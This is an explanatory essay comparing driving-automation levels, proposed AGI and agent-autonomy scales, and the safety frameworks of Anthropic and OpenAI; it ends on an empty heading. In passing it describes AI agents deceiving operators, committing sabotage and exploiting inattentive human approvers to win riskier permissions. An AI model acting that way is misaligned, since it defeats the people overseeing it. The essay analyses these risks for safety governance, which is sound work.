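A low average crash rate can also hide a specific kind of dangerous driving. Koopman and Widen argue that a driverless car should meet several other tests, such as avoiding behaviour that would be negligent in a human and not shifting risk onto vulnerable people. Waymo had good overall figures in December 2025, when it recalled its software after its taxis had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses.

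### Koopman's case for more than the minimum

Koopman's *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles* (2021) makes a narrower claim than "the middle levels are dangerous". A Level 2 or 3 vehicle might be safe, but one that does only what SAE's definitions require is unlikely to be. At Level 2, the missing part is driver monitoring that works in practice. At Level 3, there are three ways to fill the gap:

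1. The car can make sure that its driver stays ready to respond, even though she has nothing to do.
2. It can detect every failure that matters and always be able to stop in its lane. It must then operate only where such a stop is acceptably safe, such as in a slow traffic jam.
3. It can always reach a safe state by itself, which makes it a Level 4 car.

The first option is the least convincing, because the car would have to keep someone alert who has been told she needn't pay attention. The second is close to what the UN rules require, although Koopman doubts that ten seconds is long enough for complicated situations at high speed.

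In *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation* (2024), Koopman argues that lawmakers should define "Level 2+" and regulate these cars like Level 3 cars. Level 2+ cars can turn at junctions and respond to traffic lights while a driver supervises. Many US state laws on automated vehicles begin at Level 3, so a company can avoid them by saying that a person is supervising. Under this "Level 2 loophole", as Koopman calls it, the laws can cover one of two identical cars and not the other if their makers state different intentions.

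For the public, he would replace the levels with categories based on what the person has to do. His 2021 version has five:

| Category | Who or what drives? | What keeps the driving safe? | Rough SAE equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Person, with some help | Person | Level 1 and part of Level 2 |
| Supervised | Vehicle | Person watching the road | Levels 2 and 3 |
| Automated | Vehicle | Vehicle, while a person handles matters such as seat belts and cargo | Levels 4 and 5 |
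| Autonomous | Vehicle | Vehicle, which also handles those other matters | Levels 4 and 5, with extra duties |
| Road testing | Vehicle under test | Specially trained driver | None |

Koopman groups Level 3 with Level 2 because SAE still expects a Level 3 driver to notice some failures without a warning, so he doesn't think she can safely ignore the road. His scheme removes the role in which a driver may watch a film but must react at once if a wheel comes off. *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, by Widen and Koopman, presents a later version with four categories (testing, autonomous, supervisory and conventional) and adds rules for when legal responsibility passes from the machine to the person.

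These categories would be easier for drivers to understand than six numbered levels, and they would make it harder to pass off a prototype as driver assistance. They wouldn't make supervision easier, though. The obstacle experiments showed that drivers can be slow to react even when they know they are supervising.

Defenders of SAE's scale can fairly reply that the levels were never a guarantee of safety. Koopman agrees, and mainly objects to people who treat them as one. A stronger reply is that driver monitoring can make the middle levels safe, and monitoring does catch some inattention. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* quotes an interview in which a Tesla driver described forgetting to nudge the steering wheel during music or a phone call, until the car beeped and locked the driver out. But a nudge shows only that someone has a hand free. Eye-tracking cameras are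 better, but even they can't detect whether a driver has understood that the car won't brake. Koopman therefore wants the car to slow down when its driver becomes inattentive, and to stop somewhere safe if the driver stays that way, which would reduce the harm from inattention even if nobody can prevent it.

### What became of Level 3 cars

The industry has disagreed about the middle levels for a decade. *Passing the (Driving) Baton* (2017), by the law firm Warner Norcross + Judd, reports that Google and Ford then wanted to skip the stage at which drivers take over from time to time, while several other carmakers did not.

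Level 3 cars did reach the market. Honda began leasing 100 cars with a traffic-jam system in Japan in 2021. Mercedes-Benz began selling its Drive Pilot feature in Germany in 2022 and won approval in Nevada and California in 2023. BMW introduced a similar feature in Germany in 2024. Both German systems had to satisfy the UN rules, which shows that a company can build a Level 3 car that exceeds SAE's minimum and get it certified.

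They also avoided much of the difficulty by working only in limited conditions. Drive Pilot initially operated only on suitable motorways, in heavy traffic, at up to 60 km/h. Mercedes raised the limit to 95 km/h in Germany in 2025. Few people bought the feature, and it has probably covered too few miles for a meaningful crash rate.

In January 2026 Mercedes paused Drive Pilot and left it out of the updated S-Class, its flagship saloon, because of weak demand and high costs. The decision doesn't show that the system was unsafe. Mercedes shifted its focus to a Level 2 system, which can also drive on city streets but requires the driver to watch the road the whole time. General Motors, by contrast, had announced in October 2025 that it would offer eyes-off motorway driving in 2028.

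## Where do proposed levels of AGI and of agent autonomy put safety?

AI researchers took the idea of numbered levels partly from the car industry. Most of their scales rank what a system can do, and either leave out safety or place it near the top. Others rank how much a system does by itself, or set higher safety standards as capability rises.

### How "Levels of AGI" ranks systems

The best-known scale is the one that Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023). They reviewed nine earlier definitions of AGI and drew six principles from them:

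1. Define AGI by what it can do, not by how it works. It need not think like a human or be conscious.
2. Count both how many tasks a system can do and how well it does them.
3. Test mental tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but don't require a body.
4. Judge what a system could do, whether or not anyone has put it to use.
5. Choose tasks that people value in real life, even if they are hard to score.
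6. Describe a path with several levels instead of a single finishing line, as SAE did for cars.

The scale has six levels of performance and two columns, one for narrow systems that do a clearly defined task and one for general systems. The examples date from 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator | People doing small online tasks for a computer system |
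| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, a writing checker | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, a chess computer | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet |

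The percentiles compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so a model's English prose is compared with that of fluent, literate English speakers. To count as general at a given level, a system must reach that level on most mental tasks, but it can be much better or worse at some. Morris and colleagues deliberately offered no official set of tasks, and they did not specify what share a system must pass. That is reasonable for a research proposal, but a regulator couldn't yet use these levels to decide when to require a safeguard.

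No level's definition includes safety. This is partly because of the fourth principle, as Morris and colleagues did not want legal, ethical or safety obstacles to deployment to affect whether a system counts as AGI. A model could therefore reach the top level in a laboratory with no safeguards. But they intended each level to have its own list of risks, and they warned that the order in which a model gains skills may matter. A model that learned a lot of chemical engineering before it learned much ethical reasoning could be dangerous, and its overall level wouldn't show this.

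### Does misalignment appear only at the top?

Morris and colleagues discuss the risks of their AGI levels in general terms. Below Expert AGI, they expect most risks to come from what people do with AI, including deliberate misuse. They expect Expert AGI to make fewer mistakes but say it could put many people out of work. They think extreme risks are most likely to emerge at the Exceptional and Superhuman levels, where an AI might deceive its operators to achieve a badly specified goal.

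They also have a separate table for autonomy, which gives example risks for each level.

| Autonomy level | What the human does | AGI level likely to make it workable | Example risks introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Everything | None | Existing risks only |
| 1: Tool | Controls the task and automates small parts | Competent narrow AI | Loss of skills, disruption of industries |
| 2: Consultant | Calls on the AI for substantial help | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI | Too much trust, radicalisation, targeted manipulation |
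| 3: Collaborator | Works with the AI as an equal | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI | Treating AI as a person, rapid social change |
| 4: Expert | Guides the AI or does parts of the task | Expert AGI | Mass job losses, widespread listlessness, a declining sense that humans are special |
| 5: Agent | Nothing, as the AI is fully autonomous | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence | Misalignment, concentration of power |

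Misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend, first appears in the table at Autonomy Level 5, the top level. The risks in the table are only examples, and it imposes no duties on anyone at any level. Elsewhere, Morris and colleagues include alignment problems among the risks that arise on the way to superintelligence, without tying them to one level.

There is a reasonable case for putting misalignment at Level 5. Morris and colleagues write that in defining this level they implicitly assume the AI behaves as intended without constant oversight and knows when to consult a human. At lower levels, a human is still involved and may notice if the AI is pursuing the wrong aim. But drivers supervising Level 2 cars often fail to notice problems, and AI companies have since reported misbehaviour by agents that people were supposed to be overseeing.

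Morris and colleagues separate autonomy from capability because a capable model makes certain risks possible, but whether they occur also depends on the interface, task, setting and user. A more capable model gives designers more options, but they can still choose to give it less autonomy. Similarly, even if fully self-driving cars become common, learners may still need ordinary cars for lessons and tests, and other drivers may need them when bad weather blinds the sensors.

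This argument also weakens the case for leaving misalignment until Level 5. The table shows when each arrangement is likely to work well, but if autonomy is a choice, a company can let a mediocre model run unattended long before Exceptional AGI exists.

### Definitions that measure only ability

OpenAI's five stages describe only what AI can do, with no safeguards attached to any stage. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that the company had shown its staff a scale running from chatbots to "reasoners" that solve problems as well as people, then agents that take actions, "innovators" that help with inventions and, finally, AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. OpenAI sets out its safeguards in a separate policy.

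*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores models out of 100, with ten points each for ten abilities such as reasoning, mathematics, working memory and speed. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57. Safety is not one of the ten abilities. The closest measure is a test of whether a model makes up facts, which counts towards its memory score.

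A model can become more dangerous without its score changing much. General knowledge of science is worth only two points, and GPT-4 already had both, so a later model could know far more about pathogens without gaining another point there. Hendrycks and colleagues separately define some dangerous kinds of AI, including "Pandemic AI", which could engineer and produce a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. They note that such systems could arrive before or after AGI. If one arrives before, a safeguard that becomes compulsory only at AGI will come too late.

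In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose testing systems on ten mental faculties, such as attention, learning and social cognition, and reporting a profile instead of one level. They would compare each system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Morris and colleagues compared systems only with skilled adults, so the two papers' percentiles aren't interchangeable. For example, a model that codes better than 99% of the general public might be no better than an average programmer.

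Burnell and colleagues distinguish a system's abilities from its "propensities", meaning what it tends to do. These include how willing it is to take risks and how well it is aligned with human values. They expect propensities to affect safety significantly, but leave a full account of them to other research. They also warn that tests of mental ability can't replace testing a system on the work it will do.

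It makes sense to measure ability and conduct separately, because a middling combined score could mean either a weak model that behaves well or a very capable one that behaves recklessly. But these definitions do not include a measure of conduct, so anyone who wants to base safety rules on them will need a separate one.

### Robots that need to be safe only at Level 5

*Toward Embodied AGI* (Wang and Sun, 2025), a roadmap for robots, is the clearest example of putting safety at the top level. Wang and Sun propose five levels for robots with general intelligence, and judge that the robots of 2025 were between Levels 1 and 2. A Level 1 robot does one task, such as picking things up. A Level 3 robot handles many kinds of task, and a Level 5 robot can meet most everyday human needs.

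Each level also adds a requirement for the robot's body. The body must be robust at Level 1, responsive at Level 2, equipped with a full range of senses at Level 3, accurate at Level 4 and safe at Level 5. Wang and Sun use "safe" to mean that the body should have a mechanism to stop the robot from carrying out dangerous intentions.

The scale's example of a Level 2 task is grasping an object and then cutting it. A robot could therefore be using a knife three levels before its body has to be safe. It could hurt someone with a badly aimed cut, even if it had no dangerous intentions.

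Wang and Sun were writing a research agenda rather than rules for selling robots, and existing machine safety standards apply to robots at every level. They may also have thought that a robot needs a mechanism against dangerous intentions only once it can form complicated plans. Elsewhere they argue that fully capable robots should share human preferences and ethical values. Still, a reader who took the table as a list of design requirements would conclude that safety can be left until the later levels.

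They also borrowed the numbering of the car levels without its most important safety feature, which is that SAE's Level 4 cars provide their own fallback. They compare a Level 4 robot to a car that still needs a little human intervention.

### Keeping a person involved

The essay *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five levels by the user's role and raises questions about control at each level.

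| Level | User's role | What control does the user have? | Unsolved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work, and the agent acts only on request or with approval | How does the agent recognise decisions it should leave to the user? |
| 2 | Collaborator | Can edit the plan and take over the agent's work at any time | How can they hand tasks to each other smoothly? |
| 3 | Consultant | Can pause the agent and ask for changes, but may be unable to take over | When should the agent ask for advice? |
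| 4 | Approver | Approves important actions and supplies things such as passwords | How can users avoid approving requests without thinking? |
| 5 | Observer | Can read the activity logs and switch the agent off | How will the user know when to switch it off? |

The problem at Level 4 is much like the one in Level 2 cars. Someone who has approved 200 sensible requests is unlikely to read the next one carefully. A misaligned agent adds a further danger, because it could exploit the user's inattention to gradually win approval for riskier actions. The essay is more cautious about Level 5 and suggests that the risks outweigh the benefits in most cases, although full autonomy may make sense where human intervention demonstrably makes the results worse, or in a closed environment where mistakes can't affect anyone else.

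The essay proposes "autonomy certificates" to turn the levels into a safeguard. A developer would give an independent body its agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument that the agent will not exceed a certain level. The body would run its own private tests and, if the agent passed, certify the highest level at which the agent may operate. The certificate would cover only a particular model, set of tools and working environment, so the developer would have to renew it after changing any of them.

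A certificate would make it harder to quietly turn an assistant into an unsupervised agent, but it would limit an agent's autonomy, not the harm it could do. The essay itself describes one agent that can earn money on its own and another that can do so only after a user clicks "approve". They are at different levels, but in practice their risks are similar.

Measuring an agent's autonomy level is also difficult. The essay suggests testing the agent first with no human help and then with more help in each round, until it reaches a required success rate. The amount of help it needs determines its level. An agent that stops to ask for approval would correctly fail the first round. But an incompetent agent that never asks for anything would also fail, and it could get a low autonomy level even though it runs unsupervised. Evaluators would have to read the records of each test to tell the two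 apart.

### Who is liable for a Level 3 agent?

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), from the think tank Interface, proposes using autonomy levels to assign legal liability for damage, with liability moving from an agent's user to its developer as the user loses control. It takes British law on self-driving vehicles as its model.

The proposal is fairly clear about liability at the ends of its five-level scale. Users are mainly liable for agents at Levels 1 and 2, which do narrow tasks under close supervision. Developers bear more of the liability at Level 5, where the agent decides what to do and how. The proposal is inconsistent about Level 3. In its summary, responsibility starts to move to developers at Levels 3 and 4, but in its main text, users are "in charge" up to and including Level 3. If a Level 3 agent bought the wrong shares, its owner could not tell from the proposal whether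 the developer should share the loss.

It is also unclear whether strict liability suits Level 4. Normally a victim has to show that someone failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, which courts usually reserve for unusually dangerous activities, people have to pay for harm they cause even if they were careful. Interface thinks strict liability is unlikely to suit Levels 1 to 3 and may suit Level 5. For Level 4, it thinks the answer depends on whether checks such as spending approvals and limits on which websites the agent can use reduce the risk enough, but nobody has said how much is enough.

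Britain's single self-driving test for vehicles avoids some of this. Self-driving vehicles there need government authorisation. Interface acknowledges that AI agents have no equivalent, so users must take more care in choosing them. It wants neither side to escape responsibility completely, because users with no liability for highly autonomous agents might use them carelessly.

Interface hopes that liability will encourage developers to build in more points where users can intervene. It might, but a developer could also add an approval button mainly to keep the user liable. A doctor who helped to evaluate Porter and colleagues' classification of AI systems similarly worried that clinicians would take the blame when a system goes wrong, despite having little understanding of it or involvement in its work. Courts would need to ask whether a user could realistically have prevented the harm,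 not just whether the agent asked for permission.

### Asking safety to keep up with capability

In *Towards AI-45° Law*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024) at the Shanghai AI Laboratory want safety and capability to improve together. They picture a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical one. Ideally, AI would progress along a 45-degree line, gaining as much safety as capability, with some room for deviation. They argue that AI is far below the line because developers usually add safety measures after building a model and finding its weaknesses.

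If *c* is capability and *s* is safety, the law asks for

d*s*/d*t* = d*c*/d*t*

An advantage of this approach is that it applies from the start, before a model reaches a dangerous level. But it needs a common unit for safety and capability, which Yang and colleagues don't provide. Suppose a laboratory scores both out of ten and its progress follows the 45-degree line. If it rescored safety out of 100, the same progress would produce a line at about 84 degrees. Even with a common unit, a model whose safety is 20 points behind its capability would stay 20 points behind if both improved at the same rate. Safety would have to improve faster than capability until the model returned to the ideal line.

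Yang and colleagues combine the law with thresholds. Their "red lines" mark dangers such as AI that replicates itself, helps to build weapons or deceives people. A "yellow line" gives early warning that a model is approaching one. Models below the yellow line would need only basic testing and evaluation, while those above it would need much stronger safeguards. The law's goal therefore applies at every level, but its strictest safeguards apply only once a model crosses a threshold.

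They also propose five levels of trustworthiness, covering perception, reasoning, decision-making, autonomy and collaboration. Each builds on the one before. The fourth, trustworthy autonomy, includes an AI keeping its own actions within ethical limits. Developers can already give agents autonomy, so they would need to work on the fourth level before perfecting the first three.

The laboratory's later *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) has the same combination. It cites the 45-degree law but sorts models into green, yellow and red zones for seven kinds of risk. None of the models it covered had crossed a red line, and none had crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or for uncontrolled AI research.

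*SafeWork-R1* (2025) describes an attempt to train a model according to the law. The developers first improved its general abilities, then trained it for safety and capability together. They concluded that the two can improve at the same time, contrary to the common view that safety makes models less useful. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that safety and capability improved at the same rate, and the first stage of training was for capability alone.

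### A profile instead of a ladder

Porter and colleagues reject the single ladder. Their INSYTE framework scores a system from 0 to 5 on each of eight axes:

- **Design:** how loosely engineers have specified its behaviour, and how well it adapts to change.
- **Function:** how many kinds of task it does, and how complex they are.
- **Environment:** how varied its surroundings are, and how quickly they change.
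- **Independence:** how rarely a human needs to intervene, and how rarely a human needs to check on it.

The scores form a shape on a radar chart. They can combine in 6⁸ ways, or about 1.7 million, so two systems that share a level on an ordinary scale can have very different shapes.

No axis measures safety and no score makes a safeguard compulsory. The scores are meant to help engineers spot dangerous combinations, such as a rigidly programmed machine in a fast-changing place, or a system that relies on human checks but does work too complex for even an expert to check in real time. Engineers could then simplify the surroundings, change the amount of oversight or find a safeguard that doesn't depend on a person, and explain their choice in a safety case. Porter and colleagues suggest that engineers who can't decide between two scores choose the higher one, to avoid underestimating the risk.

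Sixteen researchers and practitioners tried the framework, and 15 thought it could be useful in their work. They were less sure that it would help to settle legal liability, and none of them was a lawyer. The trial tested whether people could use the framework and liked it, not whether systems with worrying profiles cause more accidents. Porter and colleagues also suggest that regulators and insurers could use the profiles to calculate an overall risk score, but this would bring back the single number that the profile was meant to replace.

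### One coding agent on three scales

An online shop might use an AI agent to fix faults in its website. The agent reads a fault report, changes a copy of the code, tests the change and asks an engineer to approve it before it goes live. The agent codes better than 90% of programmers, and the model behind it is about as good as an average skilled adult at most other mental tasks.

| Scale | Where does the agent fall? | What follows for safeguards? |
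|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | Competent AGI, at Autonomy Level 4 | Nothing is compulsory. The example risks are social ones, such as mass job losses. |
| *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* | Level 4, with the engineer as approver | The shop should guard against careless approval and decide which actions need it. A certificate could forbid Level 5. |
| INSYTE | High on complexity of tasks (4), low on speed of change (1), middling on independence from checks (3) | The engineer may be unable to check such complex work properly, so the shop should consider other safeguards, such as automatic tests. |

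The INSYTE scores are based on one reasonable reading of INSYTE's definitions. Classifying the agent on the AGI scale also takes some judgement, because someone who considered only its coding would call it Expert narrow AI.

Suppose the shop stops waiting for the engineer and lets the agent release its own fixes at night. The agent moves to Autonomy Level 5 on the scale of Morris and colleagues, which adds misalignment to the example risks, although the model itself has not changed. It also reaches Level 5 on the user-role scale if the engineer can now only watch and switch it off, so the change would not be allowed under a Level 4 certificate. Both of its independence scores on INSYTE go up.

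If the shop instead keeps the engineer's approval but gives the agent access to the live customer database, this could be the more dangerous change, since one bad command might delete every order. The agent would still be at the same level on both scales that rate autonomy with a single number. Its certificate would need renewing because it has a new tool and a new environment. Its INSYTE profile would show more varied and faster-changing surroundings, but INSYTE has no axis for the severity of harm, so the profile could look the same if the database held only old product photographs.

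## How do AI companies' safety tiers work on paper?

Unlike the proposed levels of AGI, AI companies' own safety tiers come with duties. A company sets these out in a frontier safety framework, a published policy that links the dangerous capabilities of its strongest models to safeguards. Most of the duties take effect when a model crosses a set threshold, and the company itself decides whether that has happened.

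Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote their frameworks voluntarily and have revised them several times. Such frameworks have also become a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Its AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, were modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. According to GovAI, the policy defined levels of capability and the protections each would need, and Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

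At first, "ASL-3" could mean either a kind of model or a set of protections. In October 2024 Anthropic separated the two. "Capability Threshold" now meant an ability that made the existing protections inadequate, and "ASL" meant a set of protections. Each level had two sets, one for deployment (how people use the model) and one for security (how hard the model is to steal). A model could therefore need ASL-3 security but only ASL-2 protections for deployment.

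Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, was the last in this style. The table shows what it required.

| What the model can do | What Anthropic had to do |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the list below | Apply ASL-2, the baseline for every model |
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Apply ASL-3 for deployment and security |
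| Substantially help a moderately resourced state to develop such weapons | Apply ASL-4, which Anthropic had not yet defined |
| Do all the work of an entry-level, remote AI researcher at Anthropic | Apply ASL-3 security and make a written case that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models |
| Dramatically accelerate AI progress | Apply at least ASL-4 security, and probably make a similar written case |
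| Significantly improve or automate sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks | Keep assessing the risk, with no threshold |

Models below the first threshold still had safeguards. Under ASL-2, Anthropic had to train models to avoid harmful behaviour, enforce its rules for users, run automated checks for misuse and have enough security to stop most opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 also required deployment protections that could withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and security that could keep out attackers without government backing.

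Anthropic had to show that a model was far enough below each threshold, and if it couldn't, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic had to run full tests when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one tested, which could mean a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) or six months of accumulated improvements. The six-month interval had been three months until 2024. Anthropic (2026) says in its notes on past versions that one round of tests had finished three days late and that it extended the interval to avoid rushed testing.

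The policy was much less definite about the higher levels. Anthropic left the details of ASL-4 to "a future update", although it promised to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new level by the time it had models at the level below, because dangerous abilities don't naturally arrive in groups. That reasoning is fair, but the change let Anthropic put off setting the requirements for ASL-4 until a model had nearly reached that level, when it would have the strongest commercial reasons to make them easy to meet.

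Anthropic set no threshold for cyberattacks because it wasn't sure where to put one, or whether stronger safeguards would be necessary, since the same skills help defenders. It committed to consulting experts and testing models, but it could do the testing after release.

### Version 3: plans, recommendations and reports

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, mainly because it had come to think that one company acting alone could not keep the industry's overall risk low, and has revised it several times since.

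| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| **Known weapons:** a model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Keep ASL-3 protections or something at least as strong | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing it |
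| **New weapons:** a model can stand in for the few experts able to develop new chemical or biological weapons | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and advise governments on detection and response | Make a similar argument that also covers attackers with plenty of money and staff |
| **Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings:** people rely heavily on a model that has access to sensitive assets and could plausibly commit serious sabotage | Report on its abilities, its behaviour, the monitoring and the overall risk | Make a strong argument that it will not carry out sabotage that greatly raises the odds of a later catastrophe |
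| **Automated research:** AI fully automates or dramatically accelerates the work of large, leading research teams | Pursue ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical AI development, test alignment, and publish externally reviewed reports | Make strong arguments about users backed by leading states, company insiders (including the chief executive) and the models themselves |

Anthropic sometimes promises much less than it recommends for the industry. For new weapons, it recommends that the industry have security roughly equal to SL4, the fourth of five levels defined by the think tank RAND, which is meant to stop most operations by the most capable state hackers. For itself, it promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, which it designed against weaker attackers. Anthropic expects to meet its industry recommendations for known weapons and for misaligned AI, but doesn't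 guarantee it. It states no such expectation for new weapons, and for automated research it expects only to lead the industry in reducing risk.

The threshold for misaligned AI is unusual because it depends on how people use a model as well as what the model can do. To cross it, a model needs only a "moderate" capacity for acting independently and deceiving people. A company could therefore push a model over the threshold by giving it a more sensitive job, such as helping to train its successor, without making it more capable. Morris and colleagues, by contrast, do not list misalignment as an example risk until their highest level of autonomy. Anthropic also recommends different evidence depending on the risk. A developer can initially argue that a model is incapable of serious sabotage, but will need evidence about monitoring and behaviour as incapability becomes harder to show.

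Anthropic now uses its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) mainly as a name for protections already in use. ASL-3 still means measures such as classifiers, programs that screen conversations for dangerous content, and controls on who may use a model without classifiers. Anthropic no longer uses ASLs to set requirements for future models, and it has replaced the planned ASL-4 standard with the recommended arguments. It now considers a fixed list of controls too rigid, and prefers to specify what a developer must argue and which attackers the argument must cover. It admits that developers may disagree about what counts as a good argument, and would like independent bodies or regulators to judge. Until they do, outsiders have less to check than they would with a list.

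Two new documents are meant to make up for some of this. One is a public roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic calls ambitious but achievable, and "not hard commitments". Anthropic promises to grade its own progress and to avoid weakening a goal simply because it can't meet it. One goal was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks (tricks that get past a model's safeguards) that worked at least as well as all the participants in its public reward scheme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed this in October 2026, nearly three months early.

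The other is a Risk Report, due every three to six months, which must describe the residual risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its case about misalignment on eight claims, the first of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover every publicly deployed model, whichever thresholds it has crossed. They must cover a model used only inside the company if it could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those in earlier reports. This always includes models that do large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic concludes between reports that an internal model poses much greater risks of these kinds than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of reaching that conclusion. The model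 may already be in use when the 30 days begin.

Anthropic's chief executive and the official responsible for the policy decide whether a report is adequate. Anthropic must get an outside review if the report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out too much for an outsider to judge. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a review.

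### How Anthropic's thresholds have moved

Small changes in wording can make a threshold easier or harder to cross. In version 3.1, from April 2026, Anthropic set the new weapons threshold at a model that could "significantly help" capable groups make weapons far more destructive than Covid-19. Since May, the threshold has required a model that can replace the world-leading specialists such a group would otherwise have to recruit, but the weapon need only be capable of harm comparable to Covid-19. It isn't obvious which version a given model would cross first, because the later one requires more of the model but covers less destructive weapons.

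The automated research threshold has been harder to define. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

Doubling the speed of progress is a bigger change than doubling researchers' productivity. Suppose that in a normal year, AI developers use three times as much computing power as the year before and use it three times as efficiently, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. To double the speed, they would have to make two years of progress in one, a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. Doubling the yearly gain would only raise it to 18 times.

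The July revision made this test stricter. Progress must now be twice as fast as it would be without AI's help, and also twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, measured over at least three generations of models. If human researchers were running out of ideas and would progress at only half their old speed, but AI tools brought them back up to it, AI would have doubled the rate of progress without crossing the threshold. Anthropic wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and steady progress isn't clear evidence of that. The drawback is that a company could come to depend heavily on AI researchers without triggering the safeguards attached to this threshold, though the threshold for misaligned AI might still apply.

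### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk. In the second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI kept only high and critical, saying the lower two levels had played no practical part in its work. The framework covers "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

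OpenAI tracks three categories of capability. To qualify, a category must have a plausible route to severe harm that tests can measure. The harm must also be impossible with the tools available before advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

| Category | High capability | What High requires | Critical capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic training meaningful help to create known threats | Security controls, and misuse safeguards before external release | Helps an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without a human |
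| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Security controls, misuse safeguards for external release, and misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without a human, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
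| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Security controls | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

OpenAI requires adequate safeguards for a High model before deployment, and for a Critical model during development as well. However, a High model also needs security controls during development, and a model rated High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI uses it widely inside the company.

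The gap is widest for self-improvement. OpenAI requires only security controls for a model rated High in this category, which protect it from theft and tampering. But the danger comes largely from what the model would do inside OpenAI, where it would help build other models. The framework lists a separate report on misalignment safeguards for any High model as a "potential response" to long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out long sequences of actions without human direction. But long-range autonomy is one of OpenAI's "research categories", which have no High or Critical levels of their own.

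In all three categories, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of Critical models until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls, but sets no standard for them. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the second version, noted that the responses to Critical were still unspecified. The halt would be a serious constraint, but OpenAI could end it by writing the missing standard, without approval from anyone outside the company.

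OpenAI decides a model's level in two stages. It first runs automated tests, with scores set in advance that indicate a model may have reached a threshold. Staff can then order a "deep dive", which might involve outside experts or laboratory studies. The company treats any test result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because users may later find ways to get more out of it. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leaders can reject. A board committee oversees the leaders' decisions.

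If a model doesn't reach either level, the group can recommend that OpenAI take no further action. The framework then adds no safeguards for that category, although OpenAI's general usage rules still apply. If the model seems likely to cross a threshold soon, OpenAI commits to starting work on safeguards before making a formal finding.

OpenAI was already rewriting its safety framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the framework's top level.

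By then OpenAI had also begun to require more during development than the 2025 text did. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) requires staff to monitor all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. OpenAI had rated Sol High for cybersecurity, so monitoring during training now starts below Critical, at least for models that use tools.

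### OpenAI's other set of tiers

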